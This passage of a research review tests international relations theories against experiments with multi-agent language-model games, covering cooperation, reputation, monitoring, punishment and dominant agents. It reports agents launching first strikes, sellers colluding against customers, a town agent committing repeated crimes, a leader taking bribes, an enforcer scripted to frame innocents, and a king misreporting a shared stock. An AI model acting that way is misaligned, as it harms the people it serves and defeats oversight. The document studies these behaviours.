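Because an attack ended the game, the victim could never retaliate. The experiment therefore tests fear of a first strike and provides little evidence about direct reciprocity. An attacker did lose the chance to play later periods, but Chupilkin gave the agents only a ranking of outcomes, so nobody can calculate how much that loss should have deterred an attack.

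As a rough guide, the earlier payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 make lasting peace worth 10 at δ = 0.8. An agent that thinks its partner will attack at once with probability q expects 10(1 − q) from holding back and 3(1 − q) + q from attacking, so it should hold back unless q is above 7/8. GPT-5 and Gemini games nearly always ended in an attack anyway, and across all models 51 of the 52 attacks in the basic version came in the first period. One GPT-5 agent wrote that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst payoff. An agent that reasons this way ignores how likely the worst payoff is, so a peaceful partner cannot reassure it. Sonnet agents in the same position wrote that they were holding back to see whether a mutually beneficial pattern would form. The models generated these explanations alongside their choices, and they may not be the real causes.

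Adding a third agent led to more attacks with every model, which fits Waltz's view that two great powers are safer than several. Part of the rise is expected simply because there is one more agent that could attack. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents ended in an attack in 75% of games, as they would if each agent independently attacked half the time. A third agent attacking at the same rate would raise the figure to 87.5% without any change in behaviour, and the observed 95% is only one or two more games in twenty. The Sonnet results are better evidence of a change in behaviour, because Sonnet agents never attacked in two-agent games but did so in 30% of three-agent games.

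Knowing when the game would end had the largest effect. Every game with a known end finished in an attack, including all 20 with Sonnet, and 60 of the 80 did so in the first period. Gemini agents reasoned explicitly from the tenth period back to the first. The models often followed this argument all the way, which Keohane had doubted ordinary players would do. The models differed greatly from one another, but only when the end was unknown, so neither the structure of the situation nor the character of the model explains the results alone.

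### What the messages did

Allowing public messages cut the share of games with an attack from 65% to 42.5%. The content of the messages cannot explain most of this reduction, because 33 of the 34 attacks in this version came in the first period, before agents could read any messages. Knowing that they would be able to talk seems to have made the agents more willing to wait.

In the games that continued, some agents tried to write rules. One GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without announcing it a period in advance, and another proposed that both agents attack together after such a notice. Nothing enforced these promises. In the example above, an agent that gave notice would get 1 from a mutual attack instead of 3 from a surprise attack, so a selfish agent that had decided to attack would not give notice. The rule could still help test intentions, since an agent that refused even to promise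 notice would warn its partner by refusing.

The other models' agents mostly sent reassuring messages. GPT-5 Mini agents pledged to do nothing and asked their partners to do the same, Sonnet agents wrote about partnership and trust, and Gemini agents appealed to shared gains. GPT-5 agents proposed procedures in 29% of their messages and argued openly for attack in 49%.

### Meeting again and changing partners

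Testing direct reciprocity requires a game that continues after someone defects. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four such games with six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each agent to maximise its own points and matched the models in every combination.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above. In a public goods game, three players' contributions grew by half and were then split equally among them. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differed, the cheaper seller got the lower price plus 2 and the other got the lower price minus 2, so each wanted to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, one player decided whether to entrust money to another, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns.

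Tewolde and colleagues compared single games with five variations. In one, agents played repeatedly with the same partner. In two others, they played repeatedly with changing partners and could see each partner's record. The short record covered the partner's last three rounds, and the long record also covered how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. In the last two variations, agents could hand their decision to a mediator or sign a contract. Where play was repeated, δ was 0.8. In the table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

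| Game | Single game | Same partner | Changing partners, short record | Changing partners, long record | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
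| All four | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In single games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost always, so a general habit of being nice to strangers cannot explain the cooperation in the repeated games. In the trust game, a high average can hide exploitation, because the two players together receive 20 whether the second shares the returns or keeps everything.

The δ condition predicts much less about how far agents will cooperate. Its threshold is 1/2 in both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and δ was well above it, but agents with fixed partners scored 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma and only 0.33 in the public goods game. They scored only 0.36 in the traveller's dilemma, which has the lowest threshold, 1/4, because undercutting a partner who asks for 5 gains just 1. A δ above the threshold makes cooperation possible, as the theory claims, but the models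 evidently found cooperation easier in some games than in others. Agents may have scored lower in the public goods game partly because each had two partners there instead of one, and could not punish one without also harming the other.

### Competition among models

Tewolde and colleagues also asked what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned the most. They started with equal shares of all six models and applied replicator dynamics, a procedure from evolutionary game theory. Each step multiplies a model's share by e^(0.1f), where f is its average payoff against the current mix, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. If one model steadily earns 0.5 more per game than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 5% a step, or about 148-fold over 100 steps.

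After 1,000 steps of selection, the average score with fixed partners had risen from 0.59 to 0.99, and the scores with mediators and contracts had reached 1.00. In single games, the score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as other models displaced GPT-4o, the most cooperative model. Selection therefore favoured cooperation only where partners could respond to defection. With fixed partners, a model that exploits others soon loses their cooperation, while models that return cooperation do well with one another. As exploiters become rarer, the remaining models meet more partners that also return cooperation.

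This calculation only changed the mix of six existing models, none of which learned anything. It also assumes that users can see every model's payoffs and switch freely, and it never introduces a new model designed to exploit the survivors. Still, it partly answers a question that Keohane's theory leaves open for AI agents. Owners who care only about their own results could end up choosing cooperative agents, provided the agents deal with the same partners repeatedly. Tewolde and colleagues have no comparable figure for changing partners, because the procedure needs payoffs from fixed match-ups.

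### Contracts and mediators need an enforcer

Contracts produced the highest scores because they changed the incentives. Suppose two agents in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must transfer 2 points to that partner. A lone defector then ends with 1 point instead of 3, and the partner with 2 instead of 0. Each agent now gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other or expect to meet again.

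A mediator might publish a plan to cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate their decision to it, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Agents lose nothing by delegating under this plan, and both gain if both delegate.

In each case, the experimenters' software carried out the agents' agreements, moving the points and always following the mediator's published plan. For those promises, the software was a central arbiter, so the agents were no longer under anarchy. The scores of 0.70 and 0.80 therefore show what agents can achieve when someone else enforces their agreements, and are not evidence that agents can keep order alone.

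The experiments do show that agents can write useful terms. Each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and the group chose among the proposals by vote. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other agents did. A payment service that held deposits from both sides could enforce such contracts in practice, but its owner would have the kind of power over the agents that hegemonic stability theory describes.

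### When a good record earns nothing

The low scores with changing partners count against the claim that reputation can replace direct reciprocity. By the earlier arithmetic, at δ = 0.8 news of a defection must reach at least 62.5% of later partners for agents to do better by cooperating than by defecting. Tewolde and colleagues met this condition by showing the recent record to every partner, but agents in the prisoner's dilemma still scored only 0.41.

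That calculation also depended on partners cooperating with an agent that had a clean record, and here they often did not. Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

To sustain cooperation, reputation has to reward good conduct about as reliably as it exposes bad conduct. Suppose we change the model so that every defection becomes known, but later partners cooperate with an agent with a clean record only with probability g. Constant defection is worth 3 in the first round and 1 in each later one, or 7 in total. Steady cooperation is worth 2 in the first round and 2g in each later one, or 2 + 8g in total. Cooperation therefore does at least as well as defection only if g is at least 0.625.

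Records are also hard to interpret. An agent that refused to help a known cheat and an agent that cheated an honest partner both appear as defectors unless the reader checks who their partners were. The long record included this information, but the models did worse with it, possibly because they had trouble handling so much history.

An earlier paper, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), found somewhat different results using a donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. Twelve agents played twelve rounds without meeting any partner twice. The richest six then passed their strategies on to six newcomers, and this repeated for ten generations. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over time, GPT-4o agents became less so, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little. The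 Claude agents cooperated less when the record of past play went back one step instead of three, so a longer record seems to have helped them cooperate.

Even the Claude groups succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Five runs are too few to locate a threshold, but the pattern fits the earlier claim that the same actors can settle at a high or a low level of cooperation.

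### Gossip between strangers

Newer models cooperate much more in this type of game if they can gossip. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (*Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, February 2026) tested eight models in a donation game where no pair met more than once. After each round, the recipient could send everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones of approval or disapproval. The four reasoning models (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, Qwen3-235B and o4-mini) never donated without gossip, but donated in 69% to 100% of rounds with it.

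The four chat models, which answer without extended reasoning, followed the incentives less closely. GPT-4o Mini agents donated 36% of the time even without gossip, when a self-interested agent had no reason to donate. Gossip raised the chat models' donation rates to between 60% and 99%. When Zhu and colleagues announced the last round in advance, reasoning models mostly refused to donate despite the gossip, while some chat models kept donating. Better reasoning made agents more responsive to the situation, but whether it made them more cooperative depended on the rules of the game.

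Honest reports were not essential. In one test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false complaints about everyone else. With most models, the other agents still earned more than the pair, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping them. This lessens the concern about false reports in the earlier reputation model, although two liars in a small group are only a mild threat.

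It is hard to say exactly why reputation worked here but did poorly in CoopEval. Zhu and colleagues weighted future rewards much more heavily (0.99 per round instead of 0.8) and ran each group on a single model, whereas CoopEval mixed six. Their agents also exchanged judgements instead of reading bare logs.

One of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons suggests that the judgements mattered. When they replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told the agents which number was good, and even then several models did worse. In Krasner's terms, the agents seem to have needed a norm about what deserves praise or blame as well as information about what had happened. But the experimenters designed the gossip system and made it free and universal, so the agents did not have to build or maintain it.

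Judging reputations becomes harder in groups. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) extends the theory from pairs to larger games and finds that all stable cooperative norms share the rule that agents help if every member of the group is in good standing and stop if even one is not. If each of the other members independently has a 90% chance of being in good standing, an agent following this rule will help in 81% of groups with two others but in only 39% of groups with nine others. The paper also finds that current language models, when judging reputations, forgive too readily to prevent exploitation reliably. The agents in CoopEval had nearly the opposite fault of giving too little credit for good conduct. Both faults weaken the connection between how an agent behaves and how others treat it.

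### Talk over a shared stock

Talk may matter more when agents have to agree on amounts as well as on whether to cooperate. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a common-pool resource for up to twelve months. In the fishing version, a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. The agents can therefore take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If they take 12 each, or 60 in total, the stock grows back to only 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, which is too little for a third catch of that size.

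Most of the fifteen models in the study exhausted the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for the full year in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47%. Among the more successful models, agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22% more than agents that could. The agents that could talk mainly negotiated limits and exchanged information.

A selfish newcomer that had not seen the earlier months reduced GPT-4o's survival rate from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the original members persuaded the newcomer to take less, so the existing norm could survive a new member, but not reliably.

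These failures partly reflect weak foresight in older models. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models individually for a sustainable catch, the models gave one at most 30% of the time. Reminding them what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable share extended survival by four months on average. An agent that can't work out the limit will overfish even if it tries to cooperate, so the early results are poor evidence that interests alone caused the collapse.

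In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a harsher version of the lake in September with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Each of the five agents in a group needed 7 units a round to survive, or 35 for the whole group. Some groups could only talk, while others could also write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and have the software carry them out. The table shows how often a group lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving.

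| Sustainable catch, against a need for 35 | Talk only | Talk and laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 throughout | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 32.5, with an early surplus to save | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain from laws when fish were plentiful was not statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. Neither talk nor laws helped much when fish were scarce. Agents often proposed removing a member so that the rest could live, but when a preview of the law named the member to be removed, the group passed only 1.6% of such proposals.

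This looks more like Fearon's bargaining problem than a problem of trust. The software would have enforced any law the agents passed, but they did not agree on who should lose. When Rehm started groups in the harshest version with a treasury of 100 units, 27.5% of the groups survived without starvation, nearly always with all five members. The treasury let the agents share a loss that they had refused to place on one member.

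### Conventions spread without enforcement

Agents do far better when nobody gains by breaking a rule. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random from groups of 24 and asked each to pick one of ten names. Both agents gained points if they chose the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a memory of only its last five meetings and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

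Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all settled on a single name within about fifteen rounds, while groups on the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed at a similar speed. In a simpler version with two names, an agent almost always kept its name if it had matched its first partner and switched if it had not. This was enough to spread one name through the whole group without a leader, a vote or any penalty beyond the failed match.

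The common name is a self-enforcing rule in Stein's sense. Once a group had settled on a name, it kept using it indefinitely unless the experimenters added enough agents that always used another one. The number needed depended on the model and the name. Some names spread more easily than others even when individual agents had shown no initial preference, so a group can adopt a convention for reasons unrelated to its merits.

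The naming game suits similar agents because it rewards them for making the same choice. Its results do not apply to problems like the overcrowded services, where near-copies had to make different choices.

Tewolde and colleagues also ran a version of Rousseau's stag hunt, where only mistrust gives a reason to desert. Out of a possible 5 points, agents averaged 3.67 in single games and 4.79 with a fixed partner. With changing partners, they averaged 4.96 with the short record and 4.89 with the long one, so changing partners did no harm here, though it had done a lot in the other games. Contracts averaged 4.33, lower than any form of repetition, possibly because they confused weaker models.

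### How far the predictions about reciprocity hold

The prediction about known endings has the best support, from both the security dilemma and the gossip experiment. But cooperation usually failed from the start instead of fading as the end approached.

The evidence on δ is weaker. Tewolde and colleagues tried values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma and found no clear trend with fixed partners. This doesn't contradict the theory, which mainly predicts a difference between values above and below the threshold of 1/2, because all three values are above it. But with changing partners and a short record, the score fell from 0.54 at δ = 0.7 to 0.32 at δ = 0.9, although a longer future should have made a good reputation more valuable. Zhu and colleagues varied the weight on future rewards more widely and found that cooperation generally rose with it, especially among reasoning models.

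Larger groups cooperated less when agents could gain by defecting, as the theory predicts, but most comparisons so far are between groups of two and groups of three. The naming groups show that size need not be an obstacle when agents gain nothing by defecting.

In CoopEval's mixed population, reciprocity failed when agents changed partners. The agents ran on six different models and had logs of past conduct, but no common way of judging it. Gossip solved this problem in groups that ran on a single model. An open marketplace, where agents on many models make one-off deals with strangers, would be closer to CoopEval's mixed population and would probably see a good deal of defection unless its agents came to judge conduct alike or someone enforced their contracts. Agents that share a cluster every night have the advantage of fixed partners, but they would lose much of it if their instructions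 named the last night they would work together.

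## Do monitoring and punishment change what AI agents do?

Agents that deal with strangers may need someone to enforce the rules, through detection, deterrence or prevention. Detection establishes that an agent has broken a rule, for example from the log of cancelled jobs on the shared computing cluster. Deterrence relies on punishing offenders afterwards, so that agents expect to lose more than they gain by breaking a rule. Cutting an offender's token budget would be a deterrent. Prevention makes the breach impossible, as software would if it let only a job's owner cancel it.

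Regime theory relies mainly on detection and deterrence because states can seldom make it impossible to break a rule. The equipment rules for oil tankers came close to doing so, since a ship with separate ballast tanks has little oily water to pump overboard.

Suppose a breach brings an agent a gain of G. Victims or witnesses report it with probability r, the enforcer upholds a true report with probability c, and the penalty is S. A self-interested agent does at least as well by complying if

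rcS ≥ G.

If an agent gains 10 from a breach, the penalty is 30 and half of all breaches are reported, the enforcer has to uphold at least two-thirds of true reports, or the expected penalty will be smaller than the gain. Better records can increase the share of true reports that the enforcer upholds, but not the share of breaches that get reported.

### A town where agents could commit crimes

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared all three kinds of enforcement in a simulated town, which the researchers rebuilt from the published material of an earlier simulation called Emergence World. Ten agents, all running a non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20, took one turn per simulated hour. They could work, talk, vote and propose rules, but also punch, intimidate or rob one another or set fire to buildings. The researchers chose Grok because the Grok town in Emergence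 World had been extremely violent. They registered their hypotheses in advance and completed 79 runs across four studies, which they published in November.

Some towns had no enforcement. In others, software entered every action in a signed record that nobody could alter, but offenders were not punished. In a third kind of town, the software blocked the four crimes. In the towns with punishment, victims and witnesses could report a crime, and the software penalized the offender as soon as it upheld the report. It upheld every true report in towns that also had the signed record. In the rest, it upheld true reports with probabilities taken from Australian police figures, such as 49% for intimidation and 21% for theft.

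The table shows the average number of crimes per run in the first three studies. Runs lasted three simulated days in the first two studies and two days in the third.

| | No enforcement | Record only | Punishment without the record | Punishment with the record | Crimes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 12.3 | 8.7 | – | – | 0 |
| Study 2 | 38.2 | – | 53.4 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Study 3 | – | – | 30.8 | 23.6 | – |

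Recording every action made no clear difference by itself. The three runs without enforcement in Study 1 ranged from 0 to 33 crimes, so chance could easily explain a gap of 3.6 crimes. Refusal blocked 124 attempts and kept crime at zero in all eight runs. The design ensured zero crime, since a refused action cannot take effect. One of the three crime-free towns in Study 1 still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

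In Study 2, the towns that used punishment had more crime than those without enforcement, but offenders seldom faced a penalty. Agents could report a crime only at the police station, and few went there. They reported 16% of crimes in the towns without the record and 4% in the towns with it.

In Study 3, agents could report from anywhere, and reporting rose to about a third of crimes. The software upheld 21 of 50 reports (42%) without the record and 36 of 39 (92%) with it; the other three matched no crime. Most of this improvement was built in, because the researchers had set the lower rate themselves. The number of crimes, however, depended on the agents' choices. It fell from 154 without the record to 118 with it, and the towns with the record had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs of runs. But agents in those towns had also read that a reported crime was always proven, while the others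 had read only that it might be, so the announcement may have mattered as much as the proof.

### The agent that kept offending

In Study 3, punished agents committed another crime after a median of one simulated hour. An agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties and committed 233 of the 272 crimes. Its profile contained an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including by physical confrontation, and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as further conflict. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, which gives victims a reason not to report crimes.

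Anchor may still have been following its incentives, because the expected gain from crime was larger than the expected penalty. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of Influence, which raised an agent's wages, and an upheld report took away 210. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that with a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was about 69 points with the record and 34 without it. A selfish agent that understood these odds would have kept intimidating others. With the record, which made proof certain, agents would have had to report 38% of intimidations to remove the expected gain, only slightly more than they did report. Without it, they would have had to report 78%.

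Other evidence suggests that Anchor was not calculating this way. When the researchers removed the effects of Influence in Study 2, crime fell in only three of six pairs of runs. If agents had been committing crimes for the points, crime should have fallen more consistently.

The other nine agents fit the theory better. In Study 2 they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with punishment and 9 with punishment backed by the record. In Study 3 their crimes fell from 28 without the record to 11 with it, while Anchor's fell only from 126 to 107. The numbers are small and runs varied a lot, but punishment may deter agents with little reason to offend while hardly affecting one whose instructions favour the offence. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had only one model and one main offender, so they could not test agents between these extremes. A better test would include several agents with moderate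 reasons to offend, and penalties clearly larger than the gains from offending.

### Fines on sellers that collude

Penalties worked better in simulated markets. In January 2026, Pierucci and colleagues tested their governance graph on pairs of AI sellers that chose how much of each of two goods to produce each round. The sellers ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same model or different models in a pair. The two sellers could raise their profits at customers' expense by dividing the market so that each dominated one good.

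One group of AI sellers had no rules, a second had a written ban on collusion in its instructions, and a third faced public rules enforced by software. The software issued warnings, fined sellers 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits, and could suspend them. Across 90 runs per group, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% with the ban and 5.6% with enforcement. Average collusion fell under enforcement in all six pairings of models. The ban alone had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini sellers colluded more with it than with no rules.

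According to the paper, penalties deter collusion when pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that evidence leads to a penalty, S is the expected size of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. If collusion adds $3,000 a round and p is 0.6, the expected penalty has to be at least $5,000. This is the same condition as the town's, with a single probability p in place of r times c. The software watched public market data, so detection did not depend on a victim coming forward.

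The fines did not stop sellers from breaking the rules. Software imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one warning or penalty. Sellers under enforcement also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover it. Pierucci and colleagues did not test these notices without fines, so reminders may explain part of the effect. The software also detected collusion using much the same measures that the researchers used to score it, so the experiment provides little evidence about other forms of collusion.

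### Enforcers with interests of their own

The sellers faced an honest enforcer that they could not influence. In their fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tested a dishonest one. They divided the town's ten agents among three organisations. One of these, which owned Anchor and three other agents, hosted the town. It blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged all reports. While the host was honest, no agent committed a crime in five runs. The researchers then scripted it to cheat. Over five more runs, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 false reports it made against innocent agents. More than half of the crimes harmed the host's other agents.

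In a different arrangement, each organisation kept and checked the record for itself. An action took effect only if the other two organisations accepted it, and no organisation could judge reports against its own agents. Attempts at the same kinds of cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. The organisations kept order by checking one another, without a central arbiter, which is close to what institutionalists hope for. But the researchers supplied the rules and the software that applied them.

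Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected these outcomes from the design, so the runs mainly confirm that the software worked as intended against the cheats they scripted. The agents had no means of attacking the software itself. The researchers also had a stake in the result, because two of them had designed the protocol under test and all three had designed its system of rules. They published their code and data, which makes the work easier to repeat. Requiring every other organisation's approval gives each one a veto over legitimate actions, and the study did not measure how much harm that might do.

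The researchers expected the victims of a dishonest host to give up on reporting or to strike back, but they did neither. Agents from the two honest organisations made 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host had upheld none. They attempted about as many crimes against the host's agents as when the host was honest, and nobody proposed expelling any of those agents. The earlier argument was that a platform can exploit agents only until leaving or resisting becomes the better option. That holds only if the agents notice the exploitation and respond. But these agents had been told that reported crimes were proven from the record, and they had only two simulated days to learn otherwise.

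AI enforcers can also favour agents that pay them. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 games in which five agents could contribute to a public good and one of them, the leader, could fine the others. In most of the games, members could also offer the leader payments. GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined free riders who offered nothing an average of 7.7 points and those who offered a payment an average of 1.8. When the leaders were told to put the group's earnings first, the averages were 2.3 and 0.7.

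Members running on Claude Haiku 5.5 almost never offered payments, but their leaders often fined too heavily. Fines destroy points, so they help the group only if they raise contributions enough to make up for the loss. When each contributed point returns 1.5 points to the group, the net gain is 0.5, so a fine of 6 has to bring in 12 more points of contributions to break even. When each point returns 3.5, the same fine needs to bring in only 2.4.

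Publishing every contribution, offer and fine did not reliably help. In games where a programmed free rider offered the leader a point each round, publishing this information lowered the group's earnings by 12% to 15% under two of the three sets of instructions when GPT-5.6 Luna led, and by 4.5% to 8.6% under all three when Claude Haiku 5.5 led. The information may have shown members that others were getting away with free riding, whereas Keohane expected such information to help members cooperate.

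The agents responded to fines. In the games with the programmed free rider, GPT-5.6 Luna members that had offered a payment and received a fine contributed 0.7 to 5.6 points more in the next round, depending on the version of the game. Part of this increase may be automatic, since an agent that has contributed nothing cannot contribute less. Still, these agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, and their behaviour was much closer than Anchor's to what deterrence theory assumes.

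### Agents that pay to punish

Without a host or leader, the members have to do the punishing themselves, and punishment becomes a public good that each would rather leave others to provide.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let seven agents choose in each of 15 rounds between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Each agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The experiment multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token to give another member one token or take three away. The table compares four of the models with people in a similar earlier experiment.

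| | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution, out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.9% in the final rounds | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Llama agents contributed as much as people did but hardly ever punished anyone. The possibility of punishment may have been enough to deter them from contributing less, or they may have tended to cooperate anyway. Agents running on o1-mini, an early reasoning model, mostly avoided the group with sanctions and contributed little. The o3-mini agents always joined that group but contributed only about half their tokens. All these models are from early 2025 or before, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

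Agents that do punish may choose the wrong targets. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares models of several sizes with people in a public goods game. In the final round, people contributed about 12 tokens more when punishment was possible, while the agents contributed 0.25 to 2.32 tokens less. The agents tended to punish the members that contributed most, which would discourage contributions if it had any effect. A program converted the agents' written decisions into numbers, so misreadings may account for some of this pattern.

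Earlier tests reviewed in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) found large differences between models. Claude agents punished sparingly and ended up somewhat better off, whereas Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. In a 2024 experiment, agents learned to punish those that failed to punish defectors. But when their instructions made them very bold and vengeful, nearly all the agents cheated in two of ten runs and punished any agent that tried to stop the cheating.

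Agents also seem unlikely to write rules that require them to pay to punish one another. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) let groups of six GPT-OSS-120B agents propose and vote on rules. No group proposed such a rule in 30 runs across three settings. Some rules mentioned penalties, such as 5% for contributing too little, but relied on agents to comply voluntarily. An optimisation program working outside the group produced a stricter rule for the public goods game, under which agents had to contribute everything and pay to punish anyone who did not. Groups under this rule scored 0.47 on a measure of productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own rules.

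After the researchers changed the game so that contributions destroyed value, the imposed rule stayed the same, and agents under it kept contributing and scored 0.48. Agents that wrote their own rules had weaker enforcement but adapted better, scoring 0.54.

Few studies directly compare punishment with other mechanisms. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested eight arrangements in a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 traders. Each trader could make one good but needed the other two, and could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Programmed cheats joined after round 50 and numbered 16 by round 151. The table shows the total gains per honest trader.

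| Arrangement | First 50 rounds, before the cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that guarantees both sides of a trade | 359 | 1,556 |
| Traders can cut links with bad partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Outside regulator with rising fines | 318 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court that charges a fee to hear complaints | 206 | 852 |
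| Traders pay to punish one another | 189 | 685 |

Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for paid punishment to traders leaving the punishing to others. But if nobody had punished, the market should have done about as well as with talk alone. Its traders were already far behind in the first 50 rounds, so the punishments, or the fear of them, probably caused some of the harm. Chance may also have contributed, since each arrangement was run only once.

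### How far deterrence carries over

Deterrence partly carries over to AI agents. The best evidence comes from the market sellers and the fined contributors, whose goals were directly set back by a penalty. Anchor's profile made conflict valuable in itself, so losing points may have mattered little to Anchor. The same penalty could therefore deter one agent but not another running on the same model, depending on their owners' instructions.

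Getting agents to punish offenders is a more serious problem for regime theory, which expects the members of a system without a central arbiter to do it themselves. Agents did this poorly when punishing reduced their own payoffs, but much better when it meant refusing to cooperate. The agents in CoopEval usually defected against recent defectors, and the arrangement that let traders cut links with bad partners ranked second among Ng and Shen's eight. Agents without an arbiter may therefore enforce rules more effectively by refusing to deal with offenders than by giving up some of their own payoff to harm them, provided they can find other partners.

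Prevention is more reliable for acts that software can recognise, such as cancelling another agent's job. It cannot cover everything, because software cannot always detect misleading messages between agents. Someone also has to decide which acts to block, and agents or their owners may argue over that instead.

Where punishing an agent fails, punishing its owner might still work. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that courts, contracts and liability still apply to the organisations that run agents. An owner who had to pay for Anchor's crimes could have rewritten its profile after the first fine. None of these experiments tested making owners pay.

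## Does a dominant agent help the group?

When left to themselves, agents seldom used their own resources to punish one another. Hegemonic stability theory expects one strong member to do the punishing, either because it gains enough from order to use its own resources or because it can make the others contribute. Since 2025, several experiments have placed one AI agent above the rest. Their results conflict, largely because they gave the strong agent very different powers.

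### A strong agent with no duties

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (May 2026), Borah adapted a game that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker had run with people. Four agents running on the same model share a pool worth $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each agent can normally take up to $30 a round. What remains then doubles, to a maximum of $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. The four agents can therefore take a total of $60 every round, or $15 each, and a full pool will refill.

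Each of the four agents earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of the total the group leaves behind. An agent that takes another $3 gains $1 and loses $0.75, a net gain of $0.25, while each of the other three loses $0.75. Within a single round, every agent earns the most by taking as much as it can, although this lowers the group's total earnings.

Borah compared four versions of the game. In the equal version, all four agents choose at the same time. In the boss version, three workers choose first, and the boss sees what they took and then takes up to $30. In the king version, the king also chooses last but has no limit, so it can empty the pool. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool before the three peasants choose. It may lie, and the peasants know this. The table shows how many of the five runs per model lasted all twelve rounds.

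| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | Misreporting king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average change from the equal version | – | −53% | −77% | −87% |

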